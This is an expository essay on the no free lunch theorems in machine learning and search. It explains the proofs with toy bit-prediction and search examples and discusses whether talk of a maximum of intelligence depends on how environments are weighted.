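# No free lunch theorems and whether a ceiling on intelligence depends on the environment

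## The question and the ideas it rests on

One line of argument holds that phrases such as "the most intelligent agent" and "the maximum of intelligence" mean nothing until someone specifies which environments count and how much weight each one gets. The argument rests on the no free lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s about learning and search. They show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally, and that the same is true of search algorithms. An algorithm that beats a rival on some problems loses to it by the same total amount on the rest. If the argument is sound, nobody can say whether the human mind is near the top of the range of possible intelligence or far below it without first choosing and weighting environments. Researchers have disagreed about how much the theorems matter since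 they first appeared, and the disagreement resurfaced in December 2025 in a public dispute over whether intelligence can be general at all.

### The terms, in one small task

A small task is enough to define the argument's terms. An agent receives the first three bits of a sequence, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. An *agent* is anything whose performance someone wants to judge, such as a person, an AI system, or a one-line rule. An *environment* is a problem or world that an agent faces, specified in enough detail to determine the agent's score. Here each four-bit sequence is an environment, so there are sixteen, from 0000 to 1111. The agent's *score* is 1 if it predicts the fourth bit correctly and 0 otherwise.

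The comparison uses four agents. Repeater predicts that the fourth bit will equal the third, and Switcher predicts that it will differ. Always-0 predicts 0 every time. Coin tosses a fair coin, so its expected score is one half in every environment. Repeater scores 1 in 0000 and 0 in 0101, and Switcher does the reverse. Judging which agent is better overall requires averaging their scores over environments, with a weight for each environment. An *environment distribution* is the set of these weights, which add up to 1. The *uniform average* gives each of the sixteen sequences a weight of 1/16. A *ranking* is the order of the agents by average score.

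The table below gives the averages under three distributions. The "steady" distribution gives probability 1/4 to each of the constant sequences, 0000 and 1111, and 1/28 to each of the other fourteen. The "alternating" distribution instead gives 1/4 each to 0101 and 1010, and 1/28 to each of the rest.

| Agent | Uniform weights | Steady weights | Alternating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1/2 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
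| Switcher | 1/2 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| Always-0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best possible | 1/2 | 5/7 | 5/7 |

Repeater scores 5/7 under steady weights because it is right on both heavy sequences, which contribute 1/2, and on six of the fourteen light ones, which contribute 6/28. Every agent gets the same score in the uniform column because the sixteen sequences form eight pairs that differ only in their last bit, such as 0000 and 0001. An agent that has seen three bits can't tell the two members of a pair apart, so any fixed rule is right on exactly one of them.

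The bottom row holds the *ceiling*, the highest average score that any agent could reach under a given environment distribution with given resources. Resources include data, memory and computing time, and they matter even in this toy example. Under steady weights, an agent that could not see or store the first three bits would average at most 1/2. *Headroom* is the gap between an agent's score and the ceiling. Repeater has no headroom under steady weights and 3/7 under alternating weights. Under uniform weights every agent, including a human, averages the same as a coin flip, so every agent is at the ceiling.

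Repeater and Switcher receive the same three bits, so the difference between them comes from their *inductive bias*, the preferences among hypotheses that a learner has before it sees any data. A *learner* is a rule that turns a set of labelled examples into predictions for new cases. In the bit task, the examples are the first three positions with their bits, and the new case is position four. A learner's *off-training-set error* is its error on cases that were not among its examples, which is the only error the task measures. A *free lunch* is an advantage of one algorithm over another on average over a stated set or distribution of problems. Repeater has a free lunch over Coin under steady weights but not under uniform ones.

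### From Hume to the theorems

*The Problem of Induction* (Henderson, 2022) traces the worry that past cases do not settle future ones to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and to a shorter version in "Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding", part of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In the shorter version, Hume argues that logic alone cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, because its failing to rise involves no contradiction. Nor can logic rule out that something that looks exactly like snow will taste of salt or feel like fire. Experience cannot prove such things either. Every inference from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using experience to establish that assumption is reasoning "in a circle". Hume still thought that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, but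 he could find no argument that justified trusting it.

The bit task has the same gap. After 000, both 0000 and 0001 are possible, and the three observed bits give no reason to prefer either.

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the corresponding point about machines. He defined a bias as anything, other than the requirement to fit the observed instances, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. Gordon and desJardins later started from this definition in their survey of research on how systems select their biases. A learner with no bias treats every possible function as a live hypothesis and can use data only to rule out the hypotheses that the data contradict. The remaining hypotheses include every way of filling in the unseen cases, and on any particular unseen case half of them give one answer and half the other. A vote among them is therefore always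 tied, so the learner cannot generalise. Mitchell's argument establishes that a learner needs some bias, but leaves open whether one bias could be better than another across all problems.

Wolpert and Schaffer, working separately, answered that no bias is. Wolpert had already proved, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any link between how well a rule reproduces its training examples and how well it does elsewhere. This means that anyone who trains a model to fit data and then relies on its predictions is assuming something about the physical universe. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) states that positive performance in some learning situations is balanced by an equal degree of negative performance in others. For example, Repeater scores half a point more than Coin in eight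 environments and half a point less in the other eight.

Rao, Gordon and Spears soon objected to the law in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). They accepted it as true but argued that, because it sums over all target concepts regardless of how probable each one is, it bears only on "a uniformly random universe". They proposed weighting each concept by its probability, which amounts to replacing the uniform average with an environment distribution. Harris, in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, raised a more practical objection from work on decision trees (learners that classify a case by a series of branching tests). The law implies that each learner does better than others in some circumstances and worse in others, but it doesn't describe the circumstances in which a particular learner has the advantage.

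*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learners, each has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many target functions as the other. This holds at least when scoring works roughly as in the bit task, with each prediction simply right or wrong. The paper applies the result to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learners, which holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-back part best. Over all targets, cross-validation does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that predicts the held-back part worst.

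The extension to search followed a year later. A *search algorithm* chooses which point of an unknown function to evaluate next, given the points it has already evaluated. The bit task becomes a search if the four bits lie face down and the agent turns them over one at a time until it finds a 1. An agent that goes from left to right finds a 1 within two turns in twelve of the sixteen rows, as does one that starts from the right or one that uses the first bit it uncovers to decide where to look next. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the general result for finite search problems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over all possible problems, hill climbing, which keeps moving to better neighbouring points, does no better than hill descending at finding a maximum, and neither beats random search. They chose the name "no free lunch" because an algorithm that does well on one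 class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest.

That result has led to some strong claims. In *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to the 1997 paper for a collection of foundational work in complexity science, Strauss and Balasubramanian say that anyone who shows a new algorithm winning on a set of test problems has in effect proved it worse. This is correct for the problems outside the test set if they all count equally, but someone who cares about some of them more than others need not accept it.

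In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) himself warns against reading the uniform average as a description of the world, and treats it as a tool for comparing algorithms. He presents the theorems as a formal version of concerns that go back to Hume, and applies them to science. If the input is the set-up of an experiment and the output is its result, then a target function is a set of physical laws and a learner is a scientist. If one scientist produces more accurate theories than another in some set of universes, the other does better in the remaining universes, even if all of these universes have yielded exactly the same data so far.

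### The argument in steps

The scientists matter for the argument about intelligence that follows, because they show that the theorems apply to any rule that leads from data to predictions, however complicated. The theorems therefore cover a person or an AI system as well as Repeater.

1. *Under the uniform average, all agents tie.* The pairing of sequences shows this for one small task. The theorems prove it for learning and search much more widely, under conditions on the scoring and on the set of problems.

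2. *So any ranking needs weights that are not uniform.* There might seem to be a way round this. An agent *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every environment of a stated class and better in at least one, and dominance would rank the two without any weights. But a dominant agent would also have the higher uniform average, and step 1 excludes that. Unequal weights are necessary, then, though they may not be enough. If 0000 and 0001 share a weight of nine tenths equally between them, and every other pair also splits its weight evenly, the distribution is very lopsided and every agent still scores one half. Wolpert and Macready make a related point about practice: knowing that problems have *some* structure, without knowing which, gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

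3. *So any maximum is a maximum for those weights.* Repeater reaches the ceiling under steady weights, and under alternating weights it comes last, below a coin. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric picture, an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems, and the best algorithm is the one most closely aligned with the distribution at hand.

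4. *So talk of an upper limit to intelligence is incomplete until someone supplies the weights.* The charge is incompleteness, which is milder than falsehood. Once the weights and the resources are fixed, the bit task has a perfectly definite ceiling, and each agent has a definite distance from it.

Most of the disagreement is about where the weights should come from, which the steps leave open. Some hold that the weights come only from somebody's choice of what to count, so every ranking and every ceiling is relative to the environments chosen. Others reply that the real world is highly structured and no actual agent faces anything like the uniform average, so the theorems are irrelevant to comparisons between actual agents. A third group accepts the need for weights and proposes a universal set that gives an environment more weight the shorter the computer program that generates it.

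## What the theorems prove

All three camps accept the theorems as mathematics. They disagree about how relevant an average over every possible problem is to the agents people want to compare. The proofs generalize the bit task's pairing of 0000 with 0001 by counting the ways to fill in whatever the agent has not yet seen.

### Learning: counting the functions that fit

Suppose a *target function* assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs. There are k^n such functions. A learner sees the correct labels of m < n inputs and predicts the label of an input it has not seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the no free lunch theorem for this setting by counting.

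1. A function that fits the data has to match the m labels the learner saw, but it can take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs. So k^(n−m) functions fit.
2. Pick one unseen input and one label for it. The function can still take any value at the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions have that label at that input.
3. The count in step 2 is the same for all k labels. Whichever label the learner predicts, it is right on exactly 1/k of the functions that fit.

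If each prediction is scored only as right or wrong and there are k possible labels, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of 1 − 1/k, averaged uniformly over all target functions.

There are eight functions from three inputs, A, B and C, to the labels 0 and 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and predicts the label of C. The table includes three learners. Copy predicts that C has the same label as B. Compare predicts 0 if A and B have the same label and 1 if they differ. Zero always predicts 0.

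| A | B | C (unseen) | Copy | Compare | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | right | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

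A rule for C assigns one prediction to each of the four possible pairs of labels at A and B, so there are sixteen rules. The other thirteen also score four. The rows form four pairs that differ only at C, just as the bit sequences differed only in the last bit, and any rule is right in one row of each pair. A rule that tosses coins is a mixture of the sixteen, so it also averages four.

The tie holds within each pair, so it holds for every data set, not just on average over data sets. Wolpert gives this stronger form, in which two learners have the same expected loss on inputs outside any given training set. Waiting for more informative examples doesn't help a learner, because under the uniform average no example carries information about any other input.

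In the simplest settings, all prediction rules have the same spread of results as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because, for a given rule, the list of days on which it errs determines the history, so the eight histories match the eight possible lists one to one. Someone who gives probabilities can narrow the spread, since a hedged forecast is never completely right or wrong, but the average error per day stays at one half.

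The expected error on unseen inputs is still one half when the labels are noisy. If the same kind of oatmeal is tasty on some days and not on others, a learning problem consists of probabilities for the labels, and the average is uniform over those probabilities. Every problem in which a learner has a 0.9 chance of error on some unseen input has a mirror image in which the chance is 0.1.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a larger example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18, in which inputs 4, 8 and 11 are known to have the labels 4, 8 and 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three labels, and each of the 19 possible labels for input 0 occurs in about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess that input 0 has label 0, because f(x) = x fits. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18, also fits and gives input 0 the label 9.

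Learning theory, the field that proves performance guarantees for learners, does not settle which of the two to choose. Its usual advice is to pick from a small family of functions, because a member that fits the examples well will probably fit new cases about equally well. The functions of the form ax + b make up a family of 361, and so do those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The guarantee depends on the size of the family, so it covers both equally, and both contain a function that fits the three examples perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that choosing the second family feels like cheating, since they built it around the examples. But someone who happened to choose it before seeing any data would have had the same guarantee, and would have been right if the true function were the cubic. The preference for the first family therefore comes from the person, not from the three examples.

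Without the restriction to unseen inputs, a learner could outperform others on average through memory alone. In the three-input case, a learner that stores the labels of A and B and guesses at C has an average error of 1/6 over all three inputs, while Zero has an average error of 1/2. Wolpert excludes known inputs because reproducing stored labels is not the ability in question. Most of learning theory includes them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think neither convention is clearly better when labels are noisy, because a learner still has something to estimate about an input it has seen once.

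Wolpert finds another difference between his theorems and the standard guarantees, many of which hold the target function fixed and average over the data sets it might have produced. Someone choosing a learner has the data but doesn't know the function. He argues that, however large the set of inputs, applying such a guarantee to that person's situation requires an assumption about how probable each function is. So the guarantees and the no free lunch theorems are both correct, and the theorems isolate the assumption needed to act on the guarantees.

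### Search: the same count, one point at a time

In the search theorem, X is a finite set of points, Y is a finite set of values, and the unknown function f assigns each point a value. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the points visited so far, with their values, and returns a new point. Many real algorithms return to old points, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. The performance measure can be any function of the values seen, such as the lowest value found or the number of distinct evaluations needed to reach a target. The theorem does not account for running time or the computation needed to choose each point.

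The theorem is that, for any sequence of m values and any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(sequence | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(sequence | f, m, a₂).

Here P(sequence | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains that sequence of values in its first m evaluations of f. For a deterministic algorithm this probability is 1 or 0, so each side counts the functions on which the algorithm obtains the sequence. If there are |X| points and |Y| possible values, the count is |Y|^(|X|−m), which can be proved by induction on m.

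For m = 1, the algorithm has no data yet, so it starts at the same point for every function. Exactly |Y|^(|X|−1) functions have a given value at that point, and the count is the same for any other starting point.

For the step from m to m + 1, suppose that a given sequence of m values occurs on |Y|^(|X|−m) functions. The algorithm has evaluated the same points and obtained the same values on all of these functions, so it chooses the same next point on all of them. It has not evaluated that point before, and the earlier values don't restrict the value there. The functions therefore divide equally among the |Y| possible values, and |Y|^(|X|−m−1) of them continue the sequence with any given one. How the algorithm chooses points affects which functions produce a given sequence, but not how many. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the result covers it too.

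The theorem requires distinct points because, if the algorithm revisited a point, all the functions in the group would have the same value there and would no longer divide equally by value.

The table below shows how two algorithms search three points, a, b and c, whose values are 0 or 1. The goal is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. Sweep visits a, then b, then c. Jumper starts at c, goes next to a if it found 0 and to b if it found 1, and visits the remaining point last.

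| Values at a, b, c | Sweep sees | Looks to first 1 | Jumper sees | Looks to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

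Both "sees" columns contain all eight sequences once each, in different orders. If the search stops after two looks, each pair of values appears for two functions, matching the formula 2^(3−2). Since any performance measure depends only on the sequence, its total over the eight functions is the same for both algorithms. For example, each algorithm finds its first 1 on the first look for four functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for one.

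The row-by-row comparison is less even. Sweep is faster on three functions, by one look each time. Jumper is faster on only two, by two looks on (0, 0, 1) and by one look on the other, so the margins add up to three looks on each side. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, an early version of their work, Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm outperforms another on some functions then, "loosely speaking", the reverse is true on exactly as many others. They needed the qualifier because the theorem equalises total performance, so wins and losses balance only when each is weighted by its size, as in the table.

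The tie still allows some asymmetry. Jumper beats Sweep by two looks on one function, while Sweep never beats Jumper by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this pattern a head-to-head minimax distinction, but they proved little about how common it is. Even with uniform weights, someone who minds one large loss more than several small ones would have a reason to prefer Jumper.

Because all algorithms have the same average performance, the result for the one that is easiest to analyse holds for all of them. Suppose that values run from 1 to 100, low values are good, and the algorithm evaluates twenty points. On a uniformly random function, the chance that blind search misses all ten of the best values is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Every other algorithm therefore also has about an 88% chance, averaged over all functions, of finding a value in the best tenth. The ceiling under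 uniform weights can be a respectable score, but blind search reaches it. Wolpert and Macready propose figures like this as a benchmark, since an algorithm that improves no faster on a real problem is doing no better than it would on a function drawn at random.

They prove a similar theorem for functions that change during the search. For every evaluation after the first, average performance over all the ways the function could change is the same for every search algorithm.

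### Performance as a match between agent and world

The uniform average is only one choice of weights. Wolpert's inner product formula covers them all, and it takes two steps to derive. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the problem the algorithm actually faces, so that P is the environment distribution. To find the expected performance of algorithm a after m looks, split the average according to which function is the real one:

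expected performance of a = Σ_f P(f | a, m) × (average score of a on f).

Choosing an algorithm does not change which problem one faces, so P(f | a, m) is just P(f). That gives

expected performance of a = Σ_f P(f) × (average score of a on f).

The right-hand side is the *inner product* of two lists of numbers, which means it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Each list has one entry per function. The algorithm affects the result only through the list of scores, and the world affects it only through the list of probabilities.

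In the three-point search, let the score be 1 if the algorithm finds a 1 within two looks and 0 otherwise. In the order of the table, Sweep's scores are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and Jumper's are (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). With uniform weights, both average 6/8. Suppose instead that the function with its only 1 at c has probability 1/2 and the other seven have probability 1/14 each. The inner product of scores and probabilities is then 6/14, or 3/7, for Sweep and 1/2 + 5/14, or 6/7, for Jumper.

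Wolpert and Macready call a large inner product good *alignment*, and for scores of 0 and 1 the word is literally correct. Each list, whether of scores or probabilities, can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. Both score lists contain six 1s, as any two-look algorithm's must, so their arrows have the same length. For a given distribution, the inner product therefore depends only on the angle between its arrow and the algorithm's, and it grows as the angle shrinks. All the algorithms' arrows make the same angle with the uniform distribution's arrow, forming a cone around it, which is the theorem in geometric form. If the distribution points in some other direction, some arrows on the cone are closer to it than others. An algorithm can be well aligned by luck, without anyone having designed the match.

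The ceiling is then the largest inner product that any available algorithm achieves. In the example, every two-look algorithm fails on exactly two functions, the ones where both looks find a 0. One of these is always the function with no 1s. In the best case the other has probability 1/14, so the ceiling is 1 − 2/14 = 6/7. Jumper is at the ceiling and Sweep has headroom of 3/7. As with Repeater and Switcher, moving the heavy weight would change which algorithm is at the ceiling without changing the ceiling itself. If the weight moved to the function with its only 1 at b, Sweep would be at the ceiling.

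The ceiling for a real problem can be hard to find. Wolpert and Macready note that it is often hard to write down a plausible distribution of problems, P(f), and often hard to find the best algorithm even with one. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody has written out the distribution of the instances that researchers care about, although years of work have presumably produced algorithms that are well aligned with it. In practice, designers specify P(f) implicitly when they choose which class of problems to work on.

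The corresponding formula for learning combines P(f | d), the probability that the world's target function is f given the data d, with P(h | d), the probability that the learner responds to d with the hypothesis h. The expected error is the sum, over all pairs of f and h, of P(f | d) × P(h | d) × (the off-training-set error of h when f is true). A learner generalises well to the extent that its hypotheses match the functions that are actually probable given the data.

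### The worst-case version

Another theorem called "no free lunch" has a different logical form. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it for problems with two labels in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). For any learner given m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some function solves without error, but on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error of at least 1/8. Error here means the share of all cases, including those already seen, that the learner's output gets wrong.

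The proof starts from an average and turns it into a statement about one problem.

1. Choose 2m inputs, and let every case be one of these with equal probability. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them.
2. The m examples cover at most m different inputs, so at least half of the 2m remain unseen.
3. For any unseen input, pair off the labellings that differ only at that input. The learner gets the same examples under both members of a pair and gives the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. On average over all labellings, it therefore gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. They make up at least half of all the inputs, so its overall error averages at least 1/4.
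4. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, then some labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4.
5. An error can't exceed 1. If the error on that labelling reached 1/8 less than one time in seven, its expected value would be below 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/8), which equals 1/4 and contradicts step 4.

A learner that always outputs the labelling from step 4 makes no errors on this problem, so the first learner fails at a task that another learner can do. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) turns the argument into a formal proof that a computer can check.

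The lower bound on expected error rises as the number of inputs grows relative to the number of examples. In an exercise from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the 1/4 becomes 1/2 − 1/(2r) when there are at least r times as many inputs as examples. With a hundred times as many, some problem gives an expected error of at least 0.495, barely better than random guessing. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) gives a version for more than two labels. With p labels and no more examples than half the inputs, the expected error on the worst problem is at least (p − 1)/(2p), or 0.45 for ten labels.

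Suzuki and Wang also respond to the common complaint that real inputs are never spread as evenly as in step 1. They measure the spread by an effective number of inputs, the exponential of the Rényi entropy, which equals the number of inputs when all are equally likely and is smaller when a few dominate. They show that even if this number can't exceed 2n₀, any learner with n₀ or fewer examples still fails on some problem, with the same error bounds as before. Their proof spreads the cases evenly over just 2n₀ inputs and applies the older theorem there, so it leaves open how many of the uneven problems the learner would fail on.

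The average-case theorem shows that algorithms perform equally well on average, which requires giving every problem a weight. The worst-case theorem needs no weights and shows that every learner fails on some problem. That problem can be different for each learner, so it doesn't follow that any two learners are equally good. The theorem allows one learner to beat another on nearly every problem that either will meet.

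Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a setting in which this gap is wide. Gordon Belot studied rules for predicting infinite sequences of bits. He showed, under several standards of good performance, that for every computable rule there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further cases too. The second rule therefore dominates the first, so the two are not equivalent, and showing this requires no weights. But a third rule improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end, so no rule is best. The argument about intelligence relies on no rule dominating another, which is true of the finite problems that the average-case theorems cover but not of Belot's setting.

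Ranking agents by their worst scores doesn't require choosing an environment distribution, but the ranking would be useless because no learner would do better than one that never generalises. Consider a learner that memorises its examples and tosses a coin for every other case. Whatever the labelling, its expected error is half the probability that a new case is one it hasn't seen. By the pairing in step 3, every learner's error averages at least that much over all labellings, so its worst-case error must be at least that large too.

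### Two misreadings

Wolpert warned in 2020 against misreading the theorems as a description of the world as uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who are critical of how Wolpert interprets his results, point out that in his 1996 paper he already explicitly denied claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice. He says there that some algorithms do better than others in the real world because the distribution is not uniform. The search theorem can even be stated without probabilities, and so without any assumption about which functions are likely. For any set B of functions, an algorithm's total score on B equals a constant minus its total score on all the other functions, and the constant is the same for every algorithm.

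Wolpert also proved a theorem that supports the earlier point that unspecified structure favours no algorithm. It averages uniformly over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over functions. By symmetry, each function has the same average probability across these distributions, so the algorithms tie again. An algorithm that does well for some distributions does correspondingly badly for the others. In 1996 he concluded that uniform distributions are the average case and not an odd exception. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that a uniform average over distributions needs as much justification as one over functions, and that he hasn't given any. Their objection defeats the claim that the uniform case is typical, but not the narrower point that unspecified structure favours no algorithm.

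Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, summarise their result by saying that any two algorithms are equivalent "when their performance is averaged across all possible problems". The other misreading drops this condition and takes all algorithms to do equally well on any given problem, which is false. On the function whose only 1 is at c, Jumper needs one look and Sweep needs three. Someone who has to search that function, or a hundred functions like it, should use Jumper, even though Sweep does better on other functions.

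## When the theorems hold and when they fail

The search theorem averages over every function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, but the same result holds for some much smaller sets of functions. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search algorithms perform equally well over a set of functions, on every performance measure, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function that is also in the set.

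### Closed sets

Sweep and Jumper, the two algorithms that search the points a, b and c for a 1, show the difference. Three functions have exactly one 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This set is closed, because a shuffle can only move the 1 to another point. Sweep finds the 1 in one, two and three looks respectively, and Jumper in two, three and one, so each needs six looks in total. Without (0, 0, 1), the set is no longer closed, and Sweep needs three looks in total while Jumper needs five.

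The proof in Jansen (2012), in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, works by relabelling points. Sweep reads 0, 1, 0 when it searches (0, 1, 0). The function on which Jumper reads the same values has a 0 at c, where Jumper starts. After a 0 Jumper goes to a, so the 1 is there, and the remaining 0 is at b. This function, (1, 0, 0), is a shuffle of the original, so a closed set that contains the original also contains it. Every function in the set has such a partner, and no two share one, because the full sequence of values that an algorithm reads determines the function. The two algorithms' totals over the set are therefore equal.

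If a set of functions isn't closed under shuffling, some member has a shuffle outside the set, and this is enough for two algorithms to score differently under some measure. For example, take the set of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where each function is listed by its values at points a, b and c. The missing shuffle is (0, 0, 1). Suppose an algorithm scores 1 if it sees the values 1, 0, 0 in that order and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that visits a, b, c in order scores 1 on (1, 0, 0). An algorithm that visits c, a, b would score 1 only on the missing function, so it scores 0 on both functions in the set.

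*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) extended the result to sets whose members have different probabilities. Two functions have the same *histogram* if they take each value equally often. All algorithms tie on all performance measures if and only if functions with the same histogram have the same probability. With three points and the values 0 and 1, there are four histograms (no 1s, one, two or three), shared by one, three, three and one functions respectively. These four groups can have any probabilities, as long as the functions within each group are equally likely. For example, the three functions with a single 1 could together have a probability of 97%, and no search algorithm would beat any other.

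Such a tie can leave every algorithm performing badly. If each function in a closed set has n good points among |X|, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) looks on average to find one. That is two for the three functions above, and about half a million for one good point among a million.

All search algorithms tie on a closed set of problems, but learners can still differ greatly on it. For example, the four-bit sequences with exactly one 1 form a closed set. A learner that sees the first three bits, predicts 1 after 000 and predicts 0 after anything else is always right, while Repeater is right on only two of the four sequences. This is possible because a search algorithm is scored on values it has seen, while a learner is scored on a value it has not seen, and knowing the number of 1s makes the seen bits informative about that value.

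### How rare exact ties are

A closed set that contains one function must contain every function with the same histogram, so it is a union of complete histogram groups. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give the number of non-empty closed sets as 2ʰ − 1, where h is the number of histograms. With three inputs and two possible values, there are four histograms and eight functions, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, about 6%. With four inputs there are five histograms, and 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed, about one in 2,100. With eight inputs, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ are closed. If the functions can have unequal probabilities, the chance that a randomly chosen distribution produces an exact tie between algorithms is zero.

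Igel and Toussaint also argue that the sets people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed, since most real search spaces have some notion of which points are neighbours. For example, suppose functions assign 0 or 1 to each string of bits, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The function that returns the first bit is smooth, since changing any other bit makes no difference. The parity function, which depends on whether the number of 1s is even, changes whenever one bit is flipped. Both functions take the value 1 on half of the strings, so shuffling the values of one can produce the other. A class that includes the first function but excludes functions as jagged as the second is therefore not closed.

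Streeter (2003) showed in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* that limiting the length of the functions' descriptions can also break closure. This is because a simple function can have more shuffles than there are short programs to compute them.

None of this shows that the differences between algorithms are large. The chance that two people have exactly the same height is also practically zero, yet many pairs differ by only a millimetre.

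- The count treats all sets of functions as equally likely, and almost all of them are close to random halves of the full set. When there are many functions, two given algorithms have almost the same average over a random half as over all of them, so they nearly tie although the set is not closed.
- The proof that unequal probabilities break the tie uses a contrived measure, like the one that rewards seeing exactly 1, 0, 0. The gap it guarantees is only the difference in probability between two functions with the same histogram, which can be tiny.
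- If moving 1% of the probability would turn a distribution into one with an exact tie, the average scores of any two algorithms, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most 0.02.

Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the condition guarantees only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible. The size of the advantage depends on how far the actual distribution is from one that produces a tie, and counting sets can't measure that distance.

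### Almost no free lunch

Considering only simple functions does not guarantee that a given algorithm will do well either. In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001) proved the "almost no free lunch" theorem, which states that for every function an algorithm optimises efficiently, there are many related functions on which it does badly. A search for the 30-bit string with the highest value, out of about a billion such strings, illustrates the proof.

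1. Allow the algorithm 1,024 evaluations. Sort the strings into blocks by their first 20 bits, which gives about a million blocks of 1,024 strings each.
2. The algorithm can enter at most 1,024 of the million blocks. So there must be at least one block that it enters with probability 1/1,024 or less when it searches the original function f.
3. Change f only inside that block. Give one string there a value higher than any value of f, and give the others any of the original values.
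4. Until the algorithm enters the block, it sees the same values as it would on f and makes the same choices. It therefore misses the new maximum with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

If f has two possible values, this gives at least 2¹⁰²³ altered functions. Many are hardly more complicated than f, because about 30 extra bits are enough to specify the new maximum's location. Droste and colleagues conclude that search heuristics can succeed only on functions "giving the right hints".

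The theorem shows that even if exact ties are rare, a good general-purpose algorithm won't do well on every problem that is simple enough. But it doesn't establish how likely the altered functions are. Each of them differs from f on fewer than one string in a million, and the algorithm will usually still find f's old maximum. Someone who thinks that isolated hidden peaks are rare can give these functions little weight, but that again means choosing a distribution over environments.

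### Continuous domains and self-play

The search theorem assumes finitely many points. In 2010 Auger and Teytaud argued, in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, that algorithms no longer all perform equally on average in continuous domains, such as an interval of real numbers. With three points, a separate coin toss can decide each value of a function. Doing the same for every point in an interval would produce a function too irregular for standard probability theory, which requires functions to be *measurable*, meaning roughly that they have well-defined averages. At almost every point of a measurable function, most of the nearest points have similar values, so evaluating one point gives the algorithm some information about the values around it.

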